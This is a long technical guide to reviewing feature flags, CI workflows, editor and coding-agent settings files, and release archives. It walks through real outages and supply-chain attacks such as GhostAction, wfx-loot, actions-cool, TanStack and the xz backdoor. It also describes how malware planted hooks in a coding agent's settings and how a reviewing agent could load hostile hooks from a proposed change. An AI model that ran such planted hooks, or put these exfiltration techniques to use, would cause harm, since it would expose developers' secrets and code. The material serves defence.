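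Cloudflare's outage of 18 November 2025 began with an automatically generated file. The file lists traits, called features, that the company's network uses to recognise automated traffic. A database query rebuilds it every few minutes, and Cloudflare sends it to all its servers. Cloudflare (2025) explains that a change to database permissions let the query read a second set of tables, which added duplicate entries and doubled the file's size. The software normally used about 60 features and reserved memory for at most 200. The new list exceeded that limit, and the software crashed.

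The cause was hard to recognise because the network kept recovering. The permissions change had reached only part of the database, so each five-minute run could produce a good file or a bad one. Engineers suspected an attack at first. The bad file made the newer version of the software return errors, while the older version kept running but gave all traffic a bot score of zero, which could lead customers' rules to block real visitors. Most traffic was flowing again by 14:30 UTC, about three hours after the first errors, although a Cloudflare (2025) follow-up gives the length of the outage as two hours and ten minutes.

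No reviewer could have read that file in time. A reviewer of the permissions change would have had to trace it through the query to the file, and then to the software that loads it. Checking how the reading code handles a bad file is more practical. Cloudflare's program crashed at `.unwrap()`, a Rust call that stops the program if an operation has failed. According to a later Cloudflare post, the company now forbids this call outside tests and build scripts, and a reviewer model flags violations. If the software can't read a new file, it should now keep using the previous one.

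### What defeats the trace

Searching for a key fails if the program assembles its name while running. Suppose `postage` has different rates for each country and looks up the flag by joining the country code to `_rates`. A search for `uk_rates` or `fr_rates` then finds only the settings file, not the code that uses the flag. Recording every name the lookup function receives during the tests can help, though it will miss countries that the tests don't cover.

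A more reliable control is a typed schema, a single file that lists each setting with its type, default and owner. The lookup function rejects any name that isn't in the schema. Code then refers to a constant such as `FLAG_UK_RATES`, so the compiler rejects misspellings and a symbol index can find the uses. Some older projects come close to this. *The Same Only Different* (2025) had to match settings to variables in several servers. MySQL, lighttpd, Nginx and Redis each keep all the variables in one file under the same names as the settings, but Apache httpd and Tomcat spread them over several source files. As CrowdStrike found, a schema can be wrong, so the build should check it against the code that reads the settings.

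A value may also be stored in a remote flag service. The code then contains something like `flag("new_rates", off)`, where `off` is usually only the fallback for when the service doesn't respond, though it is easy to mistake for the current value. Many services also give different customers different values, so a single "on" or "off" may not describe the flag. The team can attach a dated export of the flags and their targeting rules to the review, or let the reviewer model query the service with a read-only account.

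Reviewers often shouldn't see passwords and keys, especially if the reviewer is a model run by another company. For most reviews it is enough to know that a secret exists, what type of value it has and which code reads it, so a script can replace the value with a placeholder. This fails when the value affects what the program does. In the event-stream case, the contents of an environment variable determined whether the hidden code could run. More commonly, a database address is stored together with its password, and the placeholder hides whether a test service is connected to real customer data. The team can store the address separately and show it to the reviewer. For anything the team can't separate, a person with access has to check the value and record that they did.

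The hardest problem is a flag that changes after approval. The review of `price()` may have been correct on Monday, when `new_rates` was off everywhere, and out of date on Tuesday. Teams have several ways to deal with this:

- An audit log records who changed which flag, when, and what the old and new values were. It doesn't prevent a bad change, but it makes the cause much quicker to find, particularly if the team can see flag changes and deployments on one timeline.
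- A second approver can be required for flags that affect money, logins or customer data. If every flag needs one, people will approve without looking.
- A nightly job can compare the live values with those the reviewer saw, and reopen the review if an important one differs.
- A gradual rollout applies the new value to a few machines first. Cloudflare built a system that does this for configuration, watches for errors and restores the old value automatically. CrowdStrike also introduced staged deployment after its outage, and gave customers more control over when updates reach them.

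Gradual rollout suits changes that cause crashes or errors. It would be less useful against a wrong price, because a server that charges 390 cents instead of 450 looks healthy unless the monitoring includes the average price.

Old flags make all of this harder, and deleting them is the only permanent remedy. At a large company, this can be too much work to do by hand. *Feature Toggle Dynamics in Large-Scale Systems* (2026) cites Piranha, a tool Uber built to reduce its number of old flags, and *Automating Feature Flag Cleanup at Scale with Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) concerns language-model agents that do similar work at DoorDash. Removing a flag also requires tracing it, because the code that remains should be the branch that production uses. In `postage`, a developer or an agent that trusted `settings.ini` during the trial would have deleted the wrong branch. The setting should also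 be removed from every override file, since a leftover line can take effect when someone reuses the name.

### Combinations of flags

So far we have traced each setting separately, but flags can interact. Twenty on/off flags have 2^20, or 1,048,576, possible combinations. Testing them all at one minute each would take almost two years.

*Pairwise testing* is a common compromise that uses a small set of configurations in which every pair of flags appears in all four combinations: both off, both on, and each on without the other. Eight configurations are enough for 20 flags. The first turns every flag off. Each flag is on in four of the other seven, and no two flags are on in the same four.

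This works because two groups of four can't fit into seven settings without overlapping, so each pair of flags is on together at least once. No two groups are the same, so each flag in a pair is also on at least once while the other is off. There are 35 ways to choose four settings out of seven, so the same method works for up to 35 flags.

The table shows three of the flags in such a plan.

| Setting | `new_rates` | `member_discount` | `bulk_discount` |
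|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | off | off | off |
| 2 | on | on | off |
| 3 | on | off | on |
| 4 | on | off | on |
| 5 | on | off | off |
| 6 | off | on | on |
| 7 | off | on | on |
| 8 | off | on | off |

The eight test runs cover every pair of flags in all four combinations, but no run has all three flags on. All eight will therefore pass even if the new rates are so low that both discounts together produce a negative price.

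Tracing can close this gap for a particular piece of code. *White-Box Analysis over Machine Learning* (2021) uses taint analysis, which follows a value through a program, to find the options that affect each decision, and then combines only those. If a trace shows that `price()` depends on three flags, eight runs cover all of their combinations. A team might use pairwise testing for the whole program and full combinations for the code that a change touches. The full combinations won't include any flag that the reviewer overlooked while tracing.

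Cloudflare had an accident of this kind on 5 December 2025, less than three weeks after the earlier outage. To protect customers from a newly announced vulnerability, engineers were gradually increasing a memory limit. An internal testing tool couldn't handle the new limit, so they turned the tool off with a *kill switch*, a setting that disables a rule quickly. Cloudflare (2025) lists the conditions that had to coincide for a customer's site to fail:

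- The kill switch applied to a rule whose action was "execute", meaning that it ran another set of rules. Cloudflare had never used it on one of these before.
- The site ran on the older version of the company's software.
- The site used Cloudflare's managed set of firewall rules.

In that combination, the program skipped the rule as instructed and then tried to read the result that the rule would have produced. The bug had been in the code for years. The failure affected about 28% of the web traffic Cloudflare handles and lasted about 25 minutes. The kill switch reached every server within seconds because the system that delivered it had no gradual rollout. The "off" branch is also code and may have had less testing than the "on" branch, although people tend to regard turning something off as safe.

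### How well tools find the link

Taint analysis can automate some of the tracing. *ConfigCrusher* (2019) marks the calls that load a program's options and finds the branches and loops that those values can reach. The paper acknowledges that the analysis can miss real links and report false ones.

This approach can also fail completely on ordinary programs. When *White-Box Performance-Influence Models* (2021) tried it for comparison, the analysis ran out of memory for every option of the database H2. Three smaller programs load all their options into one shared data structure at the start. The analysis found almost nothing when it stopped at that structure, but when it followed every use of the structure, it soon timed out or ran into memory problems. Many programs store their settings this way, so a reviewer should treat an empty result from such a tool as unknown and also search for the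 key by name.

Lian and colleagues tested whether language models can find mistakes in configuration files. Their program, Ciri, gives a model the file or diff, a few solved examples and a piece of code that Ciri finds by searching for the setting's name. Ciri asks the same question several times and keeps the most common answer. They tried eight models from 2023 and 2024 on ten systems, including PostgreSQL, Redis and Django, mostly using mistakes they had created themselves.

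The best model had an F1 score of 0.79 at deciding whether a file contained a mistake and 0.65 at identifying the faulty setting. F1 combines the share of mistakes found with the share of warnings that were correct, and its maximum is 1. At best, Ciri found 45 of 51 real mistakes from other people's systems, with one false alarm. An older method that runs the software's tests with the proposed configuration found 41, but took between 20 minutes and almost four hours per file, compared with about a minute for Ciri.

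In Ciri's evaluation, adding the code improved F1 by only 0.03 for the one model tested this way. That is weak evidence against giving a reviewer code, because Ciri supplied only one snippet, the longest match, and did not follow the value to the branch it controls. The models also did much worse on mistakes that depend on another setting or on the software version, with an average F1 of about 0.3, compared with 0.8 for wrong formats and values out of range. They missed, for example, a renewal interval set for login tokens when secure login was turned off. Newer models may do better, but `postage` had the same kind of problem, with one setting that only made sense in light of another.

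The models were also better at finding mistakes in settings that many web pages mention, but they raised more false alarms about those settings. No web page mentions `new_rates`, so a model would have to rely on whatever the team gives it.

Ciri looks for values that break a rule, such as a port number that is too high. `new_rates = on` breaks no rule, and neither did Knight's flag. None of these studies tested settings chosen to cause harm, and an attacker would have good reason to pick a valid value.

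Some settings files also contain commands that an editor or coding agent runs, and the section "Checking CI definitions and other files that run automatically" covers those.

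## Checking CI definitions and other files that run automatically

A CI definition can run as soon as someone pushes it, often before anyone has reviewed it, whereas a forgotten flag has no effect until the program reads it. The CI definition may also have access to the keys that publish or deploy the program.

### How a workflow runs

GitHub Actions, GitHub's CI service, calls a CI definition a *workflow*. This one tests and deploys `postage`:

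```yaml
on: push
permissions:
  contents: read
jobs:
  build:
    runs-on: ubuntu-latest
    steps:
      - uses: actions/checkout@v7
      - run: make check
      - run: ./deploy.sh
        env:
          DEPLOY_KEY: ${{ secrets.DEPLOY_KEY }}
```

The first line names the event that starts the workflow, here a push to any branch. According to GitHub (2026), everyone with write access to the repository can start a run unless an administrator has set stricter rules, and the run uses the workflow file in the commit that triggered it. So one of them can edit this file on a throwaway branch and push it, and GitHub will run the edited version without a pull request or any change to the main branch.

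Strangers can't push to the repository, so they send pull requests from a *fork*, their own copy of it. These pull requests usually trigger the `pull_request` event, which gives the run no secrets and a read-only token. Another event, `pull_request_target`, runs the workflow file from the project's own branch with full privileges, which is useful for jobs such as labelling pull requests. It becomes dangerous if the workflow runs code from the fork, because that code gets the same privileges.

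The `permissions` lines limit the token that GitHub creates for each run, but not `DEPLOY_KEY`, a *secret* that the team keeps in GitHub's settings and the workflow requests by name.

`actions/checkout` is an *action*, a ready-made step that GitHub downloads from another repository. The `v7` after it is a tag, a name that points to a commit. Anyone with write access to the action's repository can move the tag to a different commit, and the next run will use different code even though nothing in `postage` has changed. A full commit hash, which Git calculates from the commit's contents and history, always refers to the same code.

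All the steps in a job share one machine, the *runner*, so a malicious action in the first step may be able to steal the key that only the last step uses. Moving the deployment into a separate job, which gets its own runner, reduces this risk.

The workflow also runs whatever is in `Makefile` and `deploy.sh`. Someone can misuse the key just as easily by changing `deploy.sh` as by changing the workflow, so a reviewer should read the scripts a workflow calls as carefully as the workflow itself.

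### Files that run on a developer's machine

Some files run commands on a developer's own computer, which often holds more passwords than a CI runner does.

Like a downloaded package, a project can define install hooks such as `postinstall` in its own `package.json`. These hooks run when a developer types `npm install` in a fresh copy of the repository.

The code editor VS Code reads tasks from `.vscode/tasks.json`. A task with the setting `folderOpen` starts when a developer opens the folder, usually after they have agreed to trust it. Coding agents have similar files. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, reads `.claude/settings.json`, where a project can define shell commands, called hooks, that run at set moments such as the start of a session. `.mcp.json` can list helper programs for the agent to start.

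Attackers have begun to use these files. The Shai-Hulud worm first appeared in September 2025, when it stole npm tokens and used them to publish infected versions of more packages. A new version, which infected packages from the JavaScript project TanStack on 11 May 2026, also installed itself in Claude Code session hooks and VS Code tasks, according to Akamai's *Mini Shai-Hulud*. These hooks and tasks remain after `npm uninstall`, so a developer who removes the infected package may restart the malware by opening the editor. If the altered files are in the project folder, a developer who runs `git add .` could also pass them on to colleagues.

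The wfx-loot campaign of November 2026, described below, got into a PHP package. The campaign's discoverers advised treating any machine that had "installed or opened" the package as compromised, which suggests that opening the folder may have been enough to run code.

Reviewers can list these files and search for the most common triggers:

```sh
git ls-files .github .vscode .claude .cursor .mcp.json '*package.json'
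git grep -nE 'folderOpen|SessionStart|"(pre|post)install"|"prepare"'
```

A match is often harmless, since many teams use hooks to format code or start a test server. The reviewer needs to know what command the hook runs and why that command has to run automatically. A reviewer model that works as an agent should also take its own settings from the main branch or from outside the repository. If it starts inside a copy of the proposed change, it may load hooks from that change before reading any of it.

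Editor extensions aren't in the project's repository, so reviewing the repository can't reveal a poisoned one. In May 2026 a GitHub employee installed a poisoned version of Nx Console, a VS Code extension with 2.2 million installs, and the attackers then copied around 3,800 of GitHub's private repositories. The extension's maintainers traced their own breach to the TanStack attack, according to Help Net Security's *GitHub, Grafana Labs breaches traced back to TanStack supply chain compromise* (2026). A company can limit this risk by allowing only approved extensions.

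### GhostAction

On 2 September 2025 a new workflow named "Github Actions Security" appeared in FastUUID, a Python package. It ran on every push and sent the project's publishing token to an outside server. GitGuardian (2025), a company that looks for leaked credentials, investigated it three days later and found similar commits in 817 repositories, made through 327 hijacked accounts. The company named the campaign GhostAction.

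The attacker had read each project's real workflows to learn the names of its secrets, then requested the same secrets in the new file. GitGuardian counted 3,325 of these secrets. By the time it warned the owners, the change had been reverted in 100 repositories. A second wave on 9 September pushed about 500 more commits but reached only 14 new repositories.

The file was short, and one line plainly sent a secret to an unfamiliar address. Almost any reviewer, human or model, would have questioned that line, but the attacker pushed the file from a maintainer's account and it ran immediately.

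GhostAction returned on a larger scale in 2026. ENTER.CO's *Hackers robaron accesos de GitHub y apuntaron a claves de OpenAI* reports that GitGuardian counted about 1,900 hijacked accounts and more than 30,000 repositories, with the strongest wave on 8 and 9 October. The attackers tried to take 3,174 secrets, but nobody knows how many they got, so this figure can't be compared with the 3,325 that GitGuardian reported as stolen in 2025.

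Socket, another security company, found that two accounts pushed a file named `security-audit.yml` to hundreds of repositories on 8 October as part of the same wave, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Some had been inactive for a decade. The new version also searched each project's entire Git history for keys, so it could find ones that a developer had deleted from the code years ago but never revoked.

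GitHub began blocking the workflow on 9 October, and the waves on 10 and 12 October got no secrets. Smaller waves in August and September had mostly failed too, though 26 secrets leaked from 13 repositories.

In 92 cases the attackers reused a workflow from 2025 that nobody had deleted, changing only the server address. By 5 October, owners had cleaned up just 124 of 772 affected repositories. A reviewer who read every workflow in the repository, not only the changed ones, could have found the old workflows months earlier.

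### wfx-loot

The next large campaign started on 10 November 2026. The security company Aikido discovered it and described it in *wfx-loot campaign pushes CI secret stealer to tens of thousands of repositories*.

The attacker used each stolen login to open a pull request titled "docs: dependency audit notes". It contained nothing harmful and only tested whether the login could write to the repository. A reviewer model could have read it carefully and found no problem. The account's owner was better placed to notice the attack, because they knew they hadn't opened the pull request.

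In some repositories, the attacker then ran a 1,500-line (approximately) shell script that collected passwords and cloud keys. The script reached the runner through an existing workflow, an `npm install` hook or a new workflow on a throwaway branch. According to Help Net Security's *Check your GitHub repos*, the attacker reverted the change within a minute, then deleted the run and its logs.

The published counts differ slightly because the campaign was still growing:

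| Report of Aikido's findings | Pull requests | Execution |
|---|---|---|
| Help Net Security | in 61,764 repositories, from 4,837 accounts | more than 1,800 repositories |
| TechRadar | in 61,764 repositories, from 4,837 accounts | at least 1,835 repositories |
| Cybernews | about 66,500 in total | at least 1,970 confirmed runs |

The most exact early figure, from TechRadar's *Thousands of GitHub repositories targeted in widespread attack*, means the script ran in about 3% of the repositories the attacker had tested. The later figure in Cybernews' *Large-scale attack pushes secret-stealing malware to 65K+ GitHub repos* seems to be a count of runs, and one repository can have several. All these figures leave out private repositories, where outsiders can't see what happened.

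Cybernews also reports that in `nextcloud/docker`, the attacker added the script to `update.sh`, which the project's workflow already ran. The attacker didn't need to change the workflow file, so an alert that covered only `.github/workflows/` would have missed the change.

Stolen logins seem to pass between groups. In more than 100 repositories, the wfx-loot attacker put the script into a workflow that GhostAction had left behind, although Aikido thinks different people ran the two campaigns. Some of the logins probably came from *infostealers*, malware that copies saved passwords from a computer. After Megalodon, a similar campaign in May, the security company Hudson Rock matched 331 of 978 affected usernames to infected computers (The Hacker News, 2026).

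### actions-cool

The attack on actions-cool changed nothing in the victims' repositories. In May 2026 an attacker moved every tag of `actions-cool/issues-helper`, an action that helps projects manage bug reports, to an *imposter commit*, which exists only in a fork and not in the action's own history. The same thing happened to 15 tags of a second action, `maintain-one-comment`.

Any workflow that named a version of these actions downloaded the malicious code the next time it ran. The code read credentials from the runner's memory and sent them out. Only workflows pinned to a known-good full commit hash were safe, as the security company StepSecurity told The Hacker News.

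GitHub disabled both repositories on 18 May. They came back on 16 September with the malicious tags still in place, and GitHub disabled them again, according to SC Media's *Compromised GitHub Actions re-enabled, posing supply chain risks*. Workflows that use these actions typically run every day or whenever someone opens an issue, so many probably ran the malicious code within a day of its return.

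A reviewer who had read all of the action's source code when the project adopted it would have found nothing wrong, and the project had no later change to review.

### When reading the file would have helped

In GhostAction, wfx-loot and actions-cool, the harmful commands ran before any reviewer could stop them. Other attacks exploited a workflow that anyone could have read in advance.

TanStack is the clearest example. Akamai explains that a pull request from a fork started a workflow that could write to the project's *cache*, a store of files that later runs reuse. The attackers' code left a poisoned file there. Eight hours later, a maintainer merged an ordinary change, and the release workflow loaded and ran the poisoned file. The attackers then published malicious versions of 42 packages. A reviewer who understood the cache and the event that triggered the first workflow could have found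 this weakness at any time before the attack.

Attackers also search for such weaknesses across many projects at once. In March, an Openwall security advisory (2026) warned about an automated campaign called hackerbot-claw, which looked for workflows that used `pull_request_target` or ran untrusted code from forks. On 3 April, a one-day-old GitHub account sent more than 256 malicious pull requests to open-source projects, according to SafeDep's *prt-scan*. Maintainers could read the malicious code in these pull requests, but in a badly configured project it could run before anyone reviewed it.

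| Case | What a reviewer could have read in advance | Would more context have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| GhostAction, first run | nothing | no |
| GhostAction, reused workflows | the old workflow | yes |
| wfx-loot | a harmless pull request | no |
| actions-cool | a clean version of the action | no |
| TanStack | the workflow that let forks write to the cache | yes |
| prt-scan | any workflow that ran code from forks | yes |

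A better reviewer model would not have helped in the cases marked "no" in the last column. Those projects needed limits on what an attacker could reach with a stolen login or a moved tag.

### What GitHub changed in 2026

GitHub (2026) published a security plan for Actions in March, citing attacks on several projects over the previous year. Most of the changes below come from GitHub's July summary.

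| Change | Date | On by default? |
|---|---|---|
| `actions/checkout` refuses code from forks under commonly exploited events | June | yes |
| Less trusted workflows can't write to the shared cache | June | yes |
| Administrators can restrict who and what may start a workflow | June, preview | no |
| Suspicious runs wait for approval | 28 July | yes, in public repositories |
| npm version 12 turns off install scripts | announced in June | yes |
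| A network log records which outside servers a run contacts | preview | no |

The cache change closes the route the TanStack attacker used. The npm change applies to scripts in downloaded packages, so a reviewer still needs to read the hooks in the project's own `package.json`. According to InfoQ's *GitHub Hardens npm and Actions Defaults, Drawing Debate over Delays versus Signing* (2026), the automatic changes are moderate, and teams have to opt in to the strongest protections. One of those is staged publishing for npm, which requires a maintainer to approve each release separately.

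The hold on suspicious runs has had mixed results. According to GitHub (2026), a collaborator with write access has to approve the run in a logged-in web session, so a stolen token isn't enough. The hold worked well in public repositories against Gheist, a campaign that the security company Wiz had tracked since September. Gheist planted more than 13,500 branches through over 850 hijacked accounts, and every public run that Wiz examined was still waiting for approval (Infosecurity Magazine's *Gheist Attackers Stumble in Attempt to Abuse GitHub Tokens*).

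The hold doesn't cover private repositories, and Gheist's workflows ran there. They printed secrets into the run's log, which the attacker then downloaded. Help Net Security's *Private repos still leak secrets to Gheist, a stolen GitHub token campaign* (2026) explains that GitHub normally hides secrets in logs, but only where they appear exactly as stored. Masking therefore helps with accidental leaks, but a workflow written to leak secrets can get around it by printing them in a different form.

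The wfx-loot script ran in more than 1,800 public repositories over three months after the hold began. Its changes may have been harder to recognise because many were made to existing workflows and scripts.

### The checks, in order

**Require an owner's approval.** In `CODEOWNERS`, the team names the people who must approve changes to files that run automatically:

```text
/.github/      @postage/build
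/.vscode/      @postage/build
/.claude/      @postage/build
/.mcp.json     @postage/build
package.json   @postage/build
/deploy.sh     @postage/build
```

The file has no effect until a rule for the main branch requires these approvals, and the rule should apply to administrators as well. The approval requirement works even if a filter hides `.github/` from the reviewer model. It could have stopped the weak TanStack workflow if the owner had recognised the problem. It would also have blocked GhostAction's direct commits to main branches, but the attacker could have switched to another branch, as in wfx-loot. Passing tests shouldn't replace a person's approval, because the wfx-loot script forged passing results to get around branch rules.

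**Each run should have as little access as possible.** `DEPLOY_KEY` should be in a GitHub *environment*, a group of secrets that the team can restrict to the main branch. Runs on other branches then can't read the key, and the first check controls what reaches the main branch. Together, the two checks would have stopped the GhostAction workflow from taking such a key, unless the stolen account had permission to change the rules.

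Cloud accounts need the same restriction. In the Gheist campaign, Amazon's logs showed workflows on the attacker's branches signing in to the victims' cloud accounts. A sign-in rule that accepted only the main branch would have rejected those sign-ins. Developers can also create personal access tokens without permission to edit workflows. This would block a new workflow file, but not a change to a script such as `update.sh`.

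With GitHub's new rules on who may start workflows, a team can let someone contribute code without letting them run CI. The rules have a trial mode that shows what they would block, which is worth using first because a strict rule can easily stop a legitimate release.

**Workflows should pin actions to a full commit hash.** In the example, the 40-character hash of a reviewed commit replaces `v7`, with the version number in a comment. This would have protected every project that had pinned a clean commit from the actions-cool attack.

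Whoever adds the hash should confirm that it belongs to the action's own history, because an imposter commit also has a valid hash. In a fresh clone of the action's repository, `git branch -r --contains <hash>` lists the branches that include the commit. Some projects publish releases from commits outside any branch, so an empty result is a reason to ask the maintainers.

A pinned action can still call a second action by its tag, or download a program while it runs. GitHub plans to let workflows lock indirect actions too, according to *What's Coming to GitHub Actions*, but GitHub's July summary doesn't list this among the finished changes. Pinning also blocks fixes. GitHub added its safer checkout behaviour to older versions, but a workflow pinned to an old hash won't get it until someone updates the hash. GitHub's update tool, Dependabot, can propose new versions, and since July it has waited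 until a release is at least three days old, which gives others time to notice a bad release.

**A workflow linter**, which checks a file for known mistakes, is worth running. Two free ones for GitHub workflows are actionlint, which mostly finds errors in syntax and scripts, and zizmor, which finds security problems such as dangerous events, broad permissions and unpinned actions. GitHub's own scanner, CodeQL, also covers workflows. These tools are best suited to the weaknesses that hackerbot-claw and prt-scan looked for.

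A linter would be much less useful against GhostAction. The malicious workflow ran on a push and used a publishing token, as did FastUUID's real workflow. The difference was where the token went, which is hard to check with a general rule.

GitHub reports that CodeQL 2.26.3 improves the accuracy of several of its Actions checks, but its summary gives no figures for missed problems or false alarms. A team can roughly estimate both for a linter by running it on a dozen workflows with known flaws and a dozen that an expert has approved. The flawed ones should include mistakes from the team's own history, since a tool probably handles the examples in its own documentation best.

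**Teams should get an alert when these files change outside a pull request.** The alert should cover every branch and every path in the `CODEOWNERS` example. It should go to a system outside GitHub, because the wfx-loot attacker deleted the runs and their logs. In the FastUUID case, the attacker had the publishing token for three days without releasing a bad package, so an alert on the first day would have left time to cancel the token. In wfx-loot, an alert would probably have come too late to prevent the theft, but the team could have used it to identify which secrets to replace.

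A deleted run often leaves a gap in the numbers that GitHub gives to a workflow's runs. This command prints the recent numbers for one workflow:

```sh
gh run list --workflow build.yml --limit 200 --json number --jq '.[].number'
```

A colleague may have deleted a run for an ordinary reason, so the next step is to ask why. For private repositories, cloud sign-in logs are a useful second source because they show sign-ins from branches that no longer exist.

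After a real attack, the team has to cancel both the login that made the change and the secrets the workflow could reach, or another group may use the same login. After wfx-loot, it also has to check its cloud accounts, because the script made changes to Amazon and Azure sign-in settings that still work after every password has been changed. The team should disconnect and copy an infected machine before cancelling a stolen token, because Akamai found that Mini Shai-Hulud left a program running that erased the victim's home folder if someone cancelled the token.

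## Comparing the released package with the reviewed source

A team can protect its workflows, review every file in its repository and still publish a package that differs from the reviewed source. C programs mostly reach users through a release archive that somebody builds and uploads. npm and PyPI, the registries for JavaScript and Python packages, also accept packages that maintainers build on their own machines. Reviewers read commits, so they never see a file that enters the package after the last commit.

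### Why the archive and the repository differ

Even an honest archive can differ a great deal from its repository. A Debian developer's audit of xz, Kekäläinen's *Could the XZ backdoor have been detected with better Git and Debian packaging practices?*, lists the differences for xz 5.8.1, a clean release from April 2025. The archive leaves out the CI definitions and adds dozens of files, including these:

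| Added file | Lines | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| `configure` | 26,434 | Autoconf generates it |
| `build-aux/ltmain.sh` | 11,524 | Libtool, GNU's tool for building libraries |
| `m4/libtool.m4` | 8,488 | Libtool |
| `m4/build-to-host.m4` | 274 | GNU gettext |

The last file has the same name as the one Jia Tan altered in 2024, and xz now has a legitimate use for it.

Malka (2025), in *How NixOS and reproducible builds could have detected the xz backdoor*, gives several reasons for publishing release archives. Linux distributions relied on them before Git existed. They are fixed snapshots, whereas people can rewrite a repository. They also include a ready-made `configure` script, so users don't need to install Autoconf. Malka's own distribution, NixOS, needs that script because it builds its basic tools one after another from a tiny starting program. Building xz from the repository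 requires Autoconf, but Autoconf needs xz, so NixOS uses the archive instead.

On a Debian mailing list, Theodore Ts'o wrote that newer versions of Autoconf sometimes generate a subtly broken `configure` script, so some maintainers prefer to ship one they trust. Colin Watson replied that he hadn't run into this problem for well over a decade.

The difference is easy to overlook on GitHub because a release page can offer both source archives that GitHub generates from the repository and archives that maintainers upload themselves. According to the xz disclosure, as quoted on Openwall's security list, the altered macro file was in the uploaded archives but not in the ones GitHub generated. Two people could therefore download "xz 5.6.0" from the same page and get different code.

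### Replaced archives before xz

In 2002 an intruder altered copies of OpenSSH, the remote-login software that includes `sshd`. CERT/CC (2002), which coordinates responses to security incidents, named three modified archives. According to *OpenSSH Security Advisory* (Provos, 2002), the malicious code appeared on the OpenBSD project's download server on 30 or 31 July and may have spread to servers that copied its files. The code gave the attacker control of the account used to compile the program. The project restored the original files on 1 August. That same day, Olsson (2002) forwarded a user's warning to a security mailing list in *Trojan horse in OpenSSH 3.4p1 source distribution*.

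The file-transfer server ProFTPD had a similar incident in 2010. Debian's *CVE-2010-20103* dates the backdoored archive of version 1.3.3c to between 28 November and 2 December. A hidden command gave anyone who knew it full control of the server. Johnson (2010) points out in *ProFTPD distribution servers compromised* that the compromised download site also supplied the project's mirrors. The FreeBSD operating system keeps a checksum for each archive it packages. Farmer (2010) reports in *ftp/proftpd 1.3.3c with a version which contained a backdoor* that FreeBSD's record for ProFTPD contained the backdoored file's checksum for several hours. During that time, a matching checksum meant that the user had the backdoored file.

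In July 2011 an attacker put a backdoor in the download archive of vsFTPd, another file-transfer server. A username containing `:)` opened a command line for the attacker. The archive was online for about three days, according to Leyden (2011), in *Popular FTP package download tarball poisoned*. The vsFTPd author's warning, copied in Shnurapet's *vsftpd in the news*, shows that anyone who checked his digital signature would have found it invalid. Solar Designer (2011), in *vsftpd download backdoored*, called the incident a great example of why projects should sign archives and distributions should check the signatures.

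Checking signatures would have stopped the altered vsFTPd archive but not the xz backdoor, because Jia Tan was an xz maintainer and signed the archives. A valid signature shows which key signed an archive, but not whether its contents match the reviewed commits.

### What three comparisons can show

A reviewer can compare the archive with the repository, a fresh build with the published program, or a new release with the previous one. Each comparison reveals different kinds of tampering.

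| Tampering | Archive against repository | Rebuild against published program | New release against previous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone replaces the archive on the server | visible | not visible if the rebuild uses that archive | visible |
| A maintainer adds a file to the archive, as in xz | visible, among many generated files | not visible if the rebuild uses that archive | visible, among all other changes |
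| Someone tampers with the build machine | not visible | visible | visible only in the compiled program |
| Someone commits malicious code openly | not visible | not visible | visible, among all other changes |

"Visible" means only that the comparison lists the difference. Somebody still has to recognise it.

### The archive against the repository

For `postage` 1.4, the comparison takes four commands:

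```sh
git worktree add --detach ../repo v1.4
mkdir ../archive
tar -xzf postage-1.4.tar.gz -C ../archive --strip-components=1
diff -rq -x .git ../repo ../archive
```

The reviewer should first confirm that the tag `v1.4` points to the commit that the team approved. `git archive` can pack a snapshot, but repository settings can make it leave out or rewrite files. Bunk (2024) reports in *New supply-chain security tool* that the checksums of these archives aren't reliably reproducible, so comparing the unpacked files is safer.

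A file in both the release archive and the repository should be identical in each. The usual innocent exception is a version number that a release script fills in. Files found only in the repository are mostly CI definitions and developer notes. Files found only in the archive need the most work because each should have a known origin, which a reviewer can check by regenerating the file or comparing it with the copy in the tool it came from. If a folder exists on only one side, `diff` prints a single line for it, so the reviewer has to open the folder to see what it contains.

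For xz 5.6.0, this comparison would have listed `build-to-host.m4` among dozens of legitimate files. Kekäläinen asked whether a diligent Debian packager could have spotted the problem and concluded that it was "not detectable with reasonable effort". The only clue he found was the file's version number, which was 30, while copies in other Debian packages were at 3 or 5. In his view, checking for that by hand would take an insane amount of work, and he would rather see projects abandon Autotools.

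Malka argues convincingly that people reading the file could miss the changes. But the comparison he prints with GNU's own copy immediately isolates about 30 changed or added lines. A distribution could keep checksums of every version of these macro files that GNU has published, and have a script report any file that matches none of them. Some projects modify their copies for good reasons, so the script would raise false alarms, and nobody seems to have measured how many.

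NixOS developers considered checking that archives and repositories match exactly. Malka says this doesn't really work in practice because legitimate archives differ so often. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the download tool curl, calls the difference a feature. One participant in the NixOS discussion *Reconsider reusing upstream tarballs* produced a full comparison for xz 5.6.1 and suggested explaining the differences one kind at a time. Compiled translation files, for example, can be regenerated from their text versions. Explaining the differences is slow for the first release, but a project's list of added files probably changes little from one release to the next.

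Projects can also remove the difference. The April 2024 report from Reproducible Builds (2024), a project that works to make builds repeatable, mentions that the library libntlm now publishes "minimal source-only tarballs". If an archive should hold only what is in the repository, any extra file is suspicious. Malka describes how PostgreSQL keeps the generated files but creates its archive in a repeatable way, so anyone can recreate it from the repository and check that the two copies are identical. Recreating the xz archive this way would have included GNU's clean macro file, so the result would not have matched Jia Tan's archive. Both methods depend on projects adopting them, which Malka expects to be slow.

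Kekäläinen knows of no automatic check that Debian's source archives came from the projects they are attributed to. He has found packages whose maintainers made the archive by hand because that was easier than fixing the download settings, though he knows of no malicious case.

### A rebuild against the published program

A build is *reproducible* if two people who start from the same source, with the same tools and settings, get bit-for-bit identical files. An outsider can then rebuild a distribution's published package from source and compare the two. A mismatch may mean that someone tampered with the distribution's build machine or with the package after the build.

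A reproducible build would not have exposed the xz backdoor. The distributions built their packages from Jia Tan's archive, so anyone repeating the build would have used the same archive. The altered macro file would have extracted the payload again, and the two copies of the library would have matched. A reproducible build shows that a program came from a particular source, but that source may contain malicious code.

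Malka proposes building xz twice, once from the maintainer's archive and once from the snapshot that GitHub generates. If the extra files in the archive are harmless, both builds should produce the same library. NixOS can build from the snapshot after its basic tools, including Autoconf, are available.

He tried this on a clean version of xz and then on the backdoored 5.6.1, and both times the two copies of `liblzma` were identical. The attacker's script added the payload only to Debian and RPM packages, so the NixOS build had produced a clean library from a malicious archive. After he set the environment variable `RPM_ARCH`, which the script checked for, the two copies differed. The one built from the archive was 258 KB, while the other was 210 KB, and it contained the function `_get_cpuid`, which also appeared in the valgrind errors.

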